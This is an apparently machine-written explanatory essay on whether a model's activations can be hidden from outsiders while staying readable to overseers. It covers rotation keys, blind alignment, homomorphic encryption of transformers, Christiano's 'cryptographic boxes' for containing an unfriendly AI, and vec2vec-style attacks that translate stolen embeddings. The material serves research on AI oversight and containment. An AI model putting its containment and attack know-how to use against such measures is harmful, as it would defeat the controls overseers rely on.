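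Concept mapping may not need accurate matches. A mapper who confuses barium carbonate with strontium carbonate can still find the direction that separates carbonates from oxides. Even and colleagues show that in low dimensions a mapper can recover the rotation approximately at noise levels that make exact matching impossible. Their method counts how many points lie in a cone around each of many directions, then looks for the rotation that makes the counts agree. The noise has to be small compared with 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, but it doesn't have to shrink as the number of items grows. In high dimensions this advantage disappears, because all the points are far apart and a wrong match nearly always pairs an item with one that is far from the correct match.

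### The same items or only similar ones

All these theorems assume that both sets contain the same items. This would hold if an outsider knew which 10,000 compounds the laboratory had run, but not in what order, and ran them through a language model. More often, the outsider would have activations for unknown compounds and a separate collection of compounds to compare them with, and the two collections might have few members in common even if they came from similar distributions. Even and colleagues point out that the overlap quickly disappears in small samples. If two people each draw 50 items at random from the same 10,000, they will share only 0.25 items on average.

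With no shared items, the mapper has to rely on the overall shape of the data. If the vectors follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, their distribution looks the same after any rotation, so fresh samples contain no information about *Q*, however many the mapper collects. Niu and colleagues prove that matching succeeds for this same distribution, but their algorithm works because both sets contain the same random points, so the accidental irregularities in the first set reappear in the second.

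Blind matching can fail even when both representations contain the same items. For example, three compounds might sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The distances between them are all equal, so all six ways of matching the triangle to a rotated copy fit perfectly, and an outsider can only guess which is right. An overseer with the key can undo the rotation and identify each compound from its coordinates.

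Exact symmetry of this kind defends against blind alignment, but a materials model would have to arrange its compounds symmetrically and still represent chemistry well. Partial symmetry protects only some of the information. If the data look the same when the toxicity axis is flipped, a mapper could find that axis but not which end is toxic.

### How far the thresholds apply

Unlike symmetric bell curves, real representations have clusters and long tails that could help a mapper, and near-duplicates that could make mapping harder. Using a single ρ also assumes that two models agree equally well about everything. The materials model might agree closely with a language model about crystal structure and hardly at all about laboratory habits. Its average ρ² could then be low even though an outsider could map most of the chemistry.

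The theorems hold as the number of items grows without limit and may not apply at realistic sizes. Niu and colleagues require the number of dimensions to be at least some power of log *n*, but they don't specify which. For 10,000 items, the cube of log *n* is 781, more than the 768 dimensions in the example. The 0.58 threshold might therefore not hold for a model of this size, and a mapper might also succeed well below it with a method nobody has analysed.

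Outsiders may also have clues other than the vectors. Ahmad Yarandi and Ganassali studied a mapper with two sources of information about the same items: features that can be compared directly, and a table of how strongly each pair of items is linked. The two sources together can be enough even when each alone is too weak to match any fixed share of the items. For the materials model, a rough record of how long each calculation took might make up for some of what the key hides.

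### Translation without a dictionary

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, studied the problem without assuming that the two sets are noisy copies of each other. They asked whether one could translate sperm whale calls into English without any examples of correct translations. Whales and people talk about different things, so the two languages need not have similar distributions.

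The theory assumes that the translator has a language model or some other way to judge how plausible an English sentence is. It also assumes that the correct translation rule is on a known list of candidates, never turns different messages into the same sentence, and never produces a sentence judged impossible. The translator then chooses the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall.

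Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simplified languages. In the knowledge-graph model, every sentence states a link between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". The source language has *r* words for things, the target language has *n*, and each thing in the target has *k* links on average. A number α measures how far the two languages agree about the links, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. After *m* sentences, the share of wrong translations is at most a constant times

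log *n* / (α²*k*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

More data shrinks only the part that contains *m*. The rest comes from ambiguity that no amount of data can resolve, such as when two groups of three things have the same pattern of links. This second part shrinks as *k* grows, because each extra link is another fact that a wrong translation would have to match by chance. As far as this part is concerned, a language with four times as many links per thing can therefore be translated equally well with half the agreement. In the materials model, the links might be reactions between compounds. A mapping that swapped carbonates and sulphides would soon predict reactions that don't happen.

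The other language is an unstructured set of allowed texts, and a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense in both languages. A wrong rule can be detected when it turns a real message into nonsense. If it mistranslates a share ε of messages, it goes undetected after *m* messages with a probability of about (1 − α) to the power ε*m*. Ruling out all the bad rules requires a larger *m* when there are more candidates. The error is around log(number of candidates) / (α*m*), and it stops improving once *m* reaches the size of the language.

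This result suggests that a strong key must be complex compared with what the two models have in common, because a mapper with enough data from a rich language can find a simple key. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 independent angles, and that number stays fixed however many activations the outsider collects. Making the materials model more capable could also weaken the key, since the model would represent more relations between compounds and so give a mapper more to check.

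Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed these patterns on small artificial languages, including a graph with nine source words and ten target words. They stress that neither model is meant to be realistic and that their bounds ignore how much computation is needed, so a translation could be possible in principle but take far too long to find.

They also warn that translated messages that are statistically close to plausible text can look fluent and predict well even when their meanings are wrong. This risk applies to overseers as much as to outsiders. Two speakers could hold a conversation through a faulty translator and both find it natural. An overseer who decoded the materials model by blind alignment would therefore need some compounds with known identities to check the result.

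## Whether a readable and competent code must leak

Every matching method so far relies on structure that survives the key, but this doesn't prove that some structure always survives. A code here means the rule that turns inputs or concepts into the numbers an outsider sees. If every code that an overseer can decode and a model can compute with left structure for an unkeyed mapper to exploit, there would be no point in looking for a better key.

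The best argument that a readable and competent code must leak is based on generalisation. The materials model has to propose recipes for compounds outside its training data, which it can do only by treating a new oxide much like the oxides it has already processed. A network treats two inputs alike when their vectors are similar, so a competent model must give similar compounds similar vectors. Other competent models of chemistry must do the same, so they will tend to place the same compounds close together, and blind alignment uses those shared neighbourhoods. A key that removed the neighbourhoods to prevent alignment would also make the model incompetent.

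This argument is not a theorem, but Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proved something close to it in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, for a client who adds random noise to a prompt before sending it to a language model. They showed that a weighted sum of the private information leaked and the answer quality lost can't fall below a positive constant, which depends on the problem. But noise destroys information for everybody, whereas a key holder can reverse scrambling done with the key. The paper also excludes encryption, because it assumes a commercial service that accepts only ordinary text.

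### A one-bit code

A very small code is enough to test the argument. Let *c* be 1 if a compound contains oxygen and 0 if it doesn't, and let *k* be a secret key bit. The outsider sees

*z* = *c* XOR *k*

where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The key holder recovers *c* by computing *z* XOR *k*.

Suppose that 70% of the compounds contain oxygen, that the outsider knows this, and that the developer tosses a fair coin to choose a new *k* for each compound. If the outsider sees *z* = 1, either *c* is 1 and *k* is 0 (probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), or *c* is 0 and *k* is 1 (probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The probability of oxygen is therefore 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7, the same as before the outsider saw *z*. The result for *z* = 0 is also 0.7. No amount of computing power helps the outsider, because *z* alone contains no information about *c*.

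Now suppose the developer uses the same *k* for 1,000 compounds. About 700 of the symbols will be 1 if *k* is 0, and about 300 will be 1 if *k* is 1. The outsider can count the symbols and guess that the more common one stands for oxygen. The chance that this guess is wrong is less than 1 in 10³⁷. Even with 11 compounds, the guess is right about 92% of the time.

A longer key doesn't solve this problem. A developer could hide 1,000 different properties with 1,000 fixed key bits, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, but the outsider can work out each bit separately from the base rate of its property. For the same reason, the number of possible keys is a poor measure of a permutation key's security. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates that guessing a permutation of 1,280 coordinates would succeed about once in 2¹¹³⁷² attempts, but a mapper who can recognise coordinates by their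 statistics doesn't need to guess the whole permutation at once.

If exactly half the compounds contained oxygen, the outsider would learn nothing by counting. But for any two compounds *i* and *j* with the same key, *z*ᵢ XOR *z*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ XOR *c*ⱼ, so the key cancels out, as a rotation does in the Gram matrix. The outsider could therefore sort the compounds into two groups, but wouldn't know which group contains oxygen.

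An ordinary network's weights act like a fixed key. Suppose the next layer of the materials model has to choose a higher furnace temperature for compounds with oxygen. If the layer receives only *z*, and *k* changes at random for each compound, then *z* carries no information about oxygen and no fixed weights can reliably choose the right temperature. If the layer also receives *k*, it can recover *c*, but so can anyone who reads the activations. The layer can use *z* alone only if *k* stays the same, and then an outsider can work out what *z* means by counting how often each value occurs in compounds with and without oxygen.

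### Computing without decrypting

One way around this dilemma is to compute on *z* without ever recovering *c*. The one-bit code already allows some of this. For two bits with separate keys, *z*₁ XOR *z*₂ equals (*c*₁ XOR *c*₂) XOR (*k*₁ XOR *k*₂), so someone without the keys can compute the XOR of the two hidden bits in encoded form, and the key holder can decode the answer.

The same trick fails for AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. If both key bits are 1, the hidden pairs (1, 1) and (1, 0) become (0, 0) and (0, 1). AND gives 0 for both, but the correct answers are 1 and 0, so the key holder can't tell from the result which answer is correct.

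For single bits, XOR is addition and AND is multiplication, and together they are enough to build any program. As Green (2012) explains in *A very casual introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found several encryption schemes that allowed one of these operations on encrypted data, but none that allowed both without serious limits. Standard ciphers allow neither. For example, Schneier notes in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* (2009) that doubling a number encrypted with AES, a common cipher, and then decrypting it produces gibberish. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any number of additions and multiplications.

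A toy version uses whole numbers, with a secret odd number such as 101 as the key. To encrypt a bit, add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, and another is 1 + 6 + 404 = 411. To decrypt, divide by 101 and take the remainder. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. The remainders of 712 and 411 are 5 and 7, so both decrypt to 1.

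Someone without the key can add the two encrypted numbers, or ciphertexts, to get 1,123. Its remainder is 12, which is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, the correct XOR of 1 and 1. They can also multiply the ciphertexts to get 292,632. Its remainder is 35, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, the correct AND.

The small even numbers are noise that protects the key. Without them, every encryption of 0 would be a multiple of 101, and anyone with a few of them could find the common factor. But each multiplication increases the noise. The remainders 5 and 7 became 35, and multiplying by 712 once more would make 175. Because this is more than 101, the remainder drops to 74, which is even, so the result wrongly decrypts to 0. To allow more multiplications, fully homomorphic schemes use a slow operation called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise without decrypting the data.

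### An encrypted transformer

Current systems for encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate decimal numbers and packs thousands of them into one ciphertext. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, describe how a client can use a model on someone else's server:

1. The client splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up their embeddings, encrypts them and sends them to the server. It also sends keys that allow computation but not decryption.
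2. The server multiplies the encrypted vectors by the model's weights. To compute attention, it multiplies encrypted vectors by each other.
3. CKKS can't directly compute exponentials, divisions or square roots, so the server replaces them with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range.
4. Each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs low, the server bootstraps the ciphertext and continues.
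5. The server returns an encrypted result, and the client decrypts it.

A wider range of values requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes longer to compute. To narrow the range, Fan and colleagues build rotations into the weights in advance, which spreads a few very large activations over many coordinates. Although a rotation is a weak key, here it reduces the computation needed to use a strong one.

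Homomorphic encryption of the materials model would contradict the strong claim. An overseer with the key could decrypt the activations at any layer and use the old probes on them. The model would stay competent, apart from small approximation errors. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a relative error of 0.00035 in the final activations of an encrypted language model. An outsider with only the ciphertexts could not feasibly tell one compound from another.

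The argument from generalisation fails because it confuses the vectors the model uses with the numbers an outsider sees. The model generalises because similar compounds still have similar underlying vectors. Their ciphertexts are not similar, because the encryption adds new randomness each time, so even two encryptions of the same vector look unrelated.

This counterexample assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

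### Christiano's box

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) was an early application of the idea to AI safety. Christiano imagined a developer who encrypts the whole of a program that might be extremely dangerous, then runs it on a computer kept well away from the key. If an efficient observer could detect any effect of the program on the outside world, the observer could tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So as long as the encryption holds, running the program should have no detectable effect.

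The developer then decrypts a single bit, which shows whether the program's output passed an automatic safety test. Christiano's example is a dangerous AI that must design a safe one. If the design passes, the developer runs it in encrypted form and decrypts only what the new AI produces.

In the first reply, the commenter, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected to the safety test because he thought people were very unlikely to be able to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but he agreed that the test was the weak point of the scheme. The overseer of an encrypted materials model would have a milder form of this problem, because decryption only recovers the ordinary activations and the overseer would still have to know what to look for in them.

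Another commenter thought the scheme was impossible, because Barak and colleagues had proved that no general method can scramble every program so that others can run it without learning how it works. Christiano replied that this result is about obfuscation, which lets anyone read the program's output. With homomorphic encryption, the output stays encrypted too. A chemist without the key therefore could not read the materials model's recipes. Someone with the key would have to decrypt each one, or the developer would need some form of obfuscation.

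In a third exchange, about speed, a commenter pointed out that hiding which part of memory a program uses requires every step to touch all of it. With 500 megabytes of memory, that alone could make a program 500 million times slower. The commenter added that a simulated neural network largely avoids this problem because it uses all its connections anyway. Christiano guessed that an encrypted program would run "a couple billion times slower" with the cryptography of the time and dedicated hardware, though he would not have been surprised by an eventual slowdown of only 100 times.

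He does not seem to have considered the proposal a serious plan. In a later discussion, *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, a commenter who appears to be him says he wrote the old post because he was amused by the idea of using encryption to protect people from data.

A reply from July 2026, *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, proposes to remove the unproven assumption by dividing the program among several parties. The one-bit code is a small example of this if one person holds *z* and another holds *k*, since neither can learn anything about *c* from their own bit. To share a number among three people, the developer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person one point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the number, but one person alone can learn nothing about it. If each person adds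 their points from two such lines, the three sums lie on a new line that crosses the axis at the sum of the two shared numbers. The parties can also multiply shared numbers, but they must exchange messages to do so.

This counterexample to the strong claim works even against unlimited computing power, but only if the parties don't pool their shares. It also shifts much of the work from computing to communication. One demonstration, on a simple simulation called the Game of Life, took about three times as long as an unprotected version. Transformers fare much worse. Luo and colleagues report that a two-party run of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, took 881 seconds over a slow network, 865 of them spent sending data. A scheme that uses permutation keys ran at nearly normal speed, but it exposes some of the original activations, which makes it vulnerable to attack.

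### The price in 2026

Encrypted inference has become much faster, but it is still slow. The usual test model is Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues processed a 128-token input in 366 seconds on a single H100, a common data-centre AI processor. A system by You and colleagues took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Their BERT-Base run took 24.6 seconds on one A100, an older processor, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system from 2025.

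These times cover only reading the input. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) measured the time to write the output at just under 100 seconds per token. At that speed, a 200-token recipe would take about five and a half hours.

Without encryption, reading 128 tokens takes roughly 2 trillion arithmetic operations, which an H100 can finish in about a hundredth of a second. By this rough estimate, encryption makes the model around 10,000 times slower. That slowdown is far smaller than the factor of billions Christiano estimated, but his estimate was for encrypting the program itself, whereas these systems encrypt only the data.

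*FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates that FHE generally slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and concludes that encrypting the whole development of an advanced AI is infeasible. This is convincing for training, which processes vastly more data than a single query. The post's formula is less convincing, because it doubles the amount of computation with every additional sequential step. A transformer has many such steps, yet the 2026 systems run all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B in minutes because bootstrapping keeps the computation roughly proportional to depth. A laboratory that needs a few recipes a day could train the materials model unencrypted in a secure facility and then run it encrypted, but a company that serves millions of users could not afford to run its model this way.

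### What encryption leaves open

The largest gap is that Fan, You, Yu and their colleagues all leave the model's weights unencrypted on the server. Whoever operates the server can run unencrypted compounds of their choice through the model, read the activations and map the concepts directly. These systems protect the client's data, but they don't hide how the model represents oxygen or toxicity. To hide that from the server, the developer would also have to encrypt the weights, as in Christiano's proposal. Every multiplication would then involve two ciphertexts, which takes more computation, and none of the times above include it.

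Some information is visible even if the weights are hidden. Fan and colleagues treat input length and running time as public, and they exclude attacks that use memory access patterns or physical side effects of the computation. In the materials model, input length might reveal how many elements a compound contains. The running time of a fixed series of encrypted operations doesn't depend on the hidden values, but a model that stops when its recipe is complete reveals the recipe's length. A model that sends each input through only a few of its parts would either reveal which parts it used through its memory use or have to run all of them every time.

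Whoever holds the key can read the inputs and outputs. Someone who can submit compounds and see the decrypted recipes can study the model's behaviour without access to its activations. They could find out, for example, that it always recommends 24 hours for a certain class of oxides.

Paired examples threaten homomorphic encryption much less than they threaten a rotation key. Most homomorphic schemes have a public key that anyone can use to encrypt, so they are designed to remain secure even though an outsider can produce as many pairs of plain and encrypted vectors as they like. The danger comes from the activations the overseer decrypts. If the overseer saves 10,000 of them for analysis and the file leaks, the outsider has ordinary vectors and can apply the usual matching methods.

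### The claim that survives

The strong claim is false if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, but a weaker claim may still be true. It applies to networks that generalise well, have fixed weights and unencrypted activations, and need little more computation than normal. Under this claim, an outsider with enough activations and another model similar enough for blind matching can map such a network's concepts with a feasible amount of computing. The claim has to exclude perfectly symmetrical arrangements such as the equilateral triangle.

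The argument from generalisation is stronger here. The outsider sees the same vectors that the network computes with, so similar compounds must look similar to both. The algebra supports this for rotation keys and other linear ones, but only the general argument supports it for nonlinear keys.

In an intermediate design, the developer would choose a new random rotation for every compound, and the model would represent each compound with a single vector. An outsider who sees only that vector learns nothing but its length, because the rotation is equally likely to point it in any direction. This extends the one-bit code with a fresh key to rotations. But the weights have to match the rotation, so the developer would have to convert every weight matrix for each compound. With 4,096 dimensions, converting both sides of a square matrix takes about 8,000 times as many multiplications as applying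 it to one vector. Sharing a rotation among many vectors reduces the computation per vector, but it lets the outsider compare those vectors with one another.

It also fails if the outsider can see the converted weights. If the layer's original matrix is *W* and the rotations of its input and output are *U* and *O*, the converted matrix is *W*′ = *OWU*ᵀ, and

*W*′ᵀ*W*′ = *UW*ᵀ*WU*ᵀ

The directions that *W* stretches most therefore rotate together with the compound's vector. The outsider can find those directions in *W*′ and describe each vector relative to them. This description is the same for any *U*, apart from some ambiguity about signs, so the fresh keys are no better than a fixed one.

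Proving the weak claim would require defining "close to its normal cost" and then showing that an efficient mapping method exists for every code within that limit, including nonlinear ones. This would be hard because the proof would also have to rule out any future encryption scheme that stays within the limit, and mathematicians have few tools for proving that no more efficient method exists.

One good example would refute the claim that a readable and competent code must leak. Such an example could be a network that runs on scrambled activations using a few times its normal compute, together with a proof that reading the activations without the key is as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. A public challenge would provide weaker evidence. A developer could release the scrambled activations of a competent materials model, along with an unscrambled model of the same chemistry, and invite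 others to find the toxicity direction. A failure would count only if the same people had first succeeded on an unscrambled version, and even then it would show only that the methods they tried don't work.

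## Experiments that match independently trained models without paired examples

The weak claim matters in practice only if separately trained models are similar enough to match without paired examples. Researchers first tested this on words, because English and Spanish word embeddings come from different texts but are arranged in much the same way. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, learned a linear map from one language to another without a dictionary. They trained the map against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones in the target language. They then refined the map with Procrustes alignment, using the words that matched best. Between related languages, the result rivalled methods that started from a dictionary.

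Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the method failed on some pairs of dissimilar languages, such as English and Estonian. It also did much worse when the two sets of embeddings were trained on different kinds of text or with different algorithms. A materials model would differ from a language model in both ways.

Whole texts are harder to match than words. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) points out that most words in one language have a counterpart in the other, and that a mapper can also use how often each word occurs. Neither helps with sentences, because two separately collected sets will hardly ever contain the same sentence.

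### How vec2vec works

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which they describe as the first method to translate embeddings of whole texts without paired examples. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors but doesn't know which encoder (a network that turns a text into one vector) produced them and can't run it. The attacker does know that the texts are in English and has a different encoder to experiment with.

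The translator has three kinds of parts:

1. Each space has an input adapter, a small network that converts its vectors into a common format. Call these *A*₁ and *A*₂.
2. A shared network *T* processes the converted vectors from both spaces. Its output is the shared latent space, where the two vectors for one text should coincide.
3. Each space has an output adapter, *B*₁ or *B*₂, that converts the result into a vector of that space.

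To translate a vector *u* from the first space to the second, the attacker computes *B*₂(*T*(*A*₁(*u*))). Leaving through *B*₁ instead should return *u* itself.

Without paired examples, training has to rely on indirect requirements. The adversarial loss comes from discriminators like the one in word translation. Some compare translated vectors with real ones, and others compare the two encoders' vectors in the shared latent space. The translator learns to make the two sets in each comparison indistinguishable. A reconstruction loss penalises it if a vector changes when mapped into the latent space and back to its original space.

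These two losses don't guarantee a correct translation. A translator could turn every text about chemistry into a plausible vector for some text about football, and the discriminators might not detect the error. Cycle consistency requires a vector translated into the other space and back to return to where it started. This rules out a translator that gives ten chemistry texts the same football vector, but not one that swaps the two topics in both directions. The last loss compares inner products between pairs of vectors to keep relations among translated texts consistent with those in the target space. If chemistry is close to cookery and football isn't, swapping chemistry and football increases this loss.

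Jha and colleagues tested the full method on one pair of encoders, and it matched 91% of texts correctly. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed any one of the round trip, the pairwise comparison or the discriminators in the latent space, or when they skipped tuning the training settings.

### What vec2vec could and couldn't match

The main experiment used five text encoders with 109 to 278 million parameters. Three of them (GTE, E5 and Stella) are based on the language model BERT, while GTR and the multilingual Granite have other origins. For each pair, Jha and colleagues trained a translator on two non-overlapping sets, each with a million short passages of Wikipedia text and search queries. They then translated the vectors of new passages in batches of 8,192 and checked whether the nearest real vector in the target space belonged to the same passage. The share of successes is the top-1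 accuracy, which would be about 0.0001 by chance.

Across the 20 ordered pairs, top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Six pairs are weak evidence, because the BERT-based encoders are so alike that their vectors match almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, so the accuracy of 0.82 to 1.00 there came from the translation. The team also tried methods that compare tables of distances, including the Gromov-Wasserstein method of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, and made the task easier by giving them the same 8,192 texts in both spaces. These methods still matched almost nothing between unrelated encoders.

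Results varied much more on text unlike the training data. On 8,192 hospital records, accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, but the perfect scores were between GTE and Stella, which also score 1.00 without translation. For the other BERT-based pairs, translation lowered accuracy, in one case from 0.98 to 0.60. Between unrelated encoders, accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. Even the worst of these translations kept some information, since the correct record ranked about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for guessing.

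A mapper who wants concepts doesn't need to identify individual records, so the most relevant test is the one in which Jha and colleagues compared each translated record with the vectors of 2,673 disease descriptions. A mapper might compare a translated compound with the word "toxic" in much the same way. When records were translated between unrelated encoders, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation and 76–100% when records and descriptions came from the same encoder. The translator therefore carried over some medical concepts, but far fewer than an overseer with the right encoder could read.

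The attack also needs a lot of data. Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from one encoder and reduced the number from the other. Accuracy was 0.81 with 50,000 vectors but 0.01 with 10,000. An outsider who sees one vector for each real compound in a narrow field might therefore have too few for this method. For example, the record of amine-grown metal oxides that Jia and colleagues studied contains only 5,010 structures.

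Training was also unstable. In 15 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, a related pair of encoders yielded 14 translators with at least 80% accuracy. An unrelated pair yielded only three in 15 runs with the same training budget. The main results come from the best of several initialisations, each of which took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Measuring accuracy requires paired examples, so an attacker without any would have to choose among runs by other signs, such as the training losses or whether the translated records make sense.

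### A simpler method

Dar removed most of these costs. His method, mini-vec2vec, has no discriminators and assumes that one orthogonal matrix, slightly relaxed in practice, is enough to carry one space onto the other. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average from each set of vectors and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters and compute the cosines between the cluster centres.
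3. Find the matching of centres that makes the two tables of cosines most alike.
4. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times, then describe every text by its cosines with all 600 matched centres. These descriptions are comparable across the two spaces.
5. Pair each text in one set with the average of the 50 texts in the other set whose descriptions are most similar, and compute a rotation from these rough pairs with Procrustes alignment.
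6. Apply the rotation, pair each text with the average of its 50 new nearest neighbours, compute a fresh rotation and blend it with the old one. After 50 to 100 rounds, make one last correction with 500 clusters.

The clusters solve two problems with the matching methods in the theorems. First, the two sets have no texts in common, but both contain passages about films and football, so both should have clusters for those topics. Second, matching 20 centres is far easier than matching 10,000 items, and a standard search finds a good answer in seconds. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because it is only the starting guess for the later rounds.

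Dar set aside 8,192 of 60,000 passages for testing and split the rest between the two encoders, giving each about 26,000 vectors. On the same 20 encoder pairs as vec2vec, average top-1 accuracy over three runs ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. One encoder pair often gave worse results until Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30, but even the worse runs matched about 90% of texts.

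| Encoders | Untranslated | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | vec2vec, hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E5 to GTE (both BERT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Dar tested only on passages from the same collection as the training data, so nobody knows whether the simpler method would also do better on hospital records.

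A rotation key would not slow this attack, because rotation does not change the clusters or cosines. A key that stretches the space would interfere with the method as it stands. A mapper could try whitening both sets first, though Dar did not test this.

With the averages removed, the cosine between a translated vector and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71. If these figures roughly correspond to ρ, the correlation in the theorems, then matching worked with ρ² between 0.24 and 0.50, below the 0.58 that Niu and colleagues' algorithm needs. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they assume random vectors without the clusters found in real text. But a developer can't assume that lowering a model's ρ² below 0.58 makes it safe.

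### From text encoders to a restricted model

These encoders are a favourable case for the attacker. They all read English and learned to place passages with similar meanings close together, and in the main tests they processed passages from one collection. Jha and colleagues state their hypothesis only for networks with the same objective and the same kind of input, but a materials model reads crystal structures and learns to predict recipes. Its activations also come from the middle of a computation, whereas embeddings are outputs designed to be compared.

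The researchers' tests with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions together, give some idea of how well translation works as models diverge. Translating passages from CLIP to Granite succeeded 72% of the time, and the reverse direction 35%. Between CLIP and GTE, almost no translations succeeded in either direction. The researchers also used the Granite-to-CLIP translator to search for photographs by their captions. The right photograph was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors and 0.3% by chance. Granite has never processed an image, so a mapper can link a model to a new kind of data through another model that handles both kinds. For materials, the connecting model could be a language model trained on chemistry.

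Matching an image model directly to a text model is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, matched vision and language representations without known pairs, but their solver handles only small sets, and the two sets must largely cover the same items.

Edamadaka and colleagues found that scientific models can arrange the same compounds similarly even when their inputs are quite different. But they gave every model the same items and knew which vector belonged to which item, so they measured similarity without trying to find the matching. No published experiment seems to have run vec2vec or mini-vec2vec between a materials model and a language model, although this would be one of the easiest tests of the whole idea.

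Different training objectives may distort distances systematically. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed two ways of training a simplified model to place related items together. With enough data, both ways rank all the distances in the same order, but a squared distance *D* in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)) in the other, where *t* is a training setting. If *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73, so the larger is no longer twice the smaller. A mapper would therefore find a mismatch when comparing distances but perfect agreement when comparing nearest neighbours. For a simple linear network, Shi and colleagues also prove that random starting weights can leave a stretch in the final representation, much like a stretching key. A common penalty on large weights removes this effect. Their experiments on larger networks contradicted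 several of these predictions, so the theory is at best a partial guide.

### A translator trained along with the model

*DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) also translates between separate spaces, but it trains two encoders together on paired data, such as chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. Each encoder has its own space, and one extra layer learns to translate its vectors into the other space.

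An ordinary transformer layer adds its input to its output, so an untrained translator built this way passes vectors through almost unchanged. With such a layer, training moved the two encoders into the same coordinates. When Gokmen and colleagues removed the added input, the translator had to convert between the encoders' coordinates itself. Direct comparison of the vectors in each pair then showed no alignment in the final models, yet translation still worked. With satellite images, the translator picked out the matching radar or optical image from 4,000 candidates in 77–79% of cases.

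An overseer with the translator can convert between the two spaces, as a developer would want, but the learned translation was close to a single rotation with a change of scale. The spaces appeared unrelated in the alignment test, which compared vectors without rotating them first. Two identical arrangements in different orientations would also appear unrelated in that test, so the result is no evidence that a blind mapper would fail. In a control without the translation objective, the relation between the spaces was much less like a rotation, which suggests that joint training produced most of the similarity. Training a translator for the overseer could therefore make the model easier for outsiders to match.

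Gokmen and colleagues also describe a theorem by Balestriero and LeCun about similar encoders trained separately on each kind of data. If the training examples are two observations of the same scene, the encoders learn the same representation up to a rotation. Paired samples reveal that rotation, but the averages and correlations of unpaired data do not. Matching the encoders without pairs therefore requires finer features of the data, such as clusters.

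A possible defence is therefore to push a model's vectors towards a symmetric bell curve, the distribution that hides a rotation from a mapper whose two sets share no items. The training method behind DuoJEPA includes a term with this aim, but it acts on the output of a small network attached to the encoder during training, so the encoder's own vectors may still have clusters. Nobody seems to have tested whether a stronger version of the term would defeat mini-vec2vec. Even a stronger version would not stop a mapper who had vectors for the same compounds in both spaces.

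### The dispute over what models share

Much of the interest in blind alignment comes from a broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learned from different kinds of data. The main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, the researchers listed the ten images nearest to its image according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

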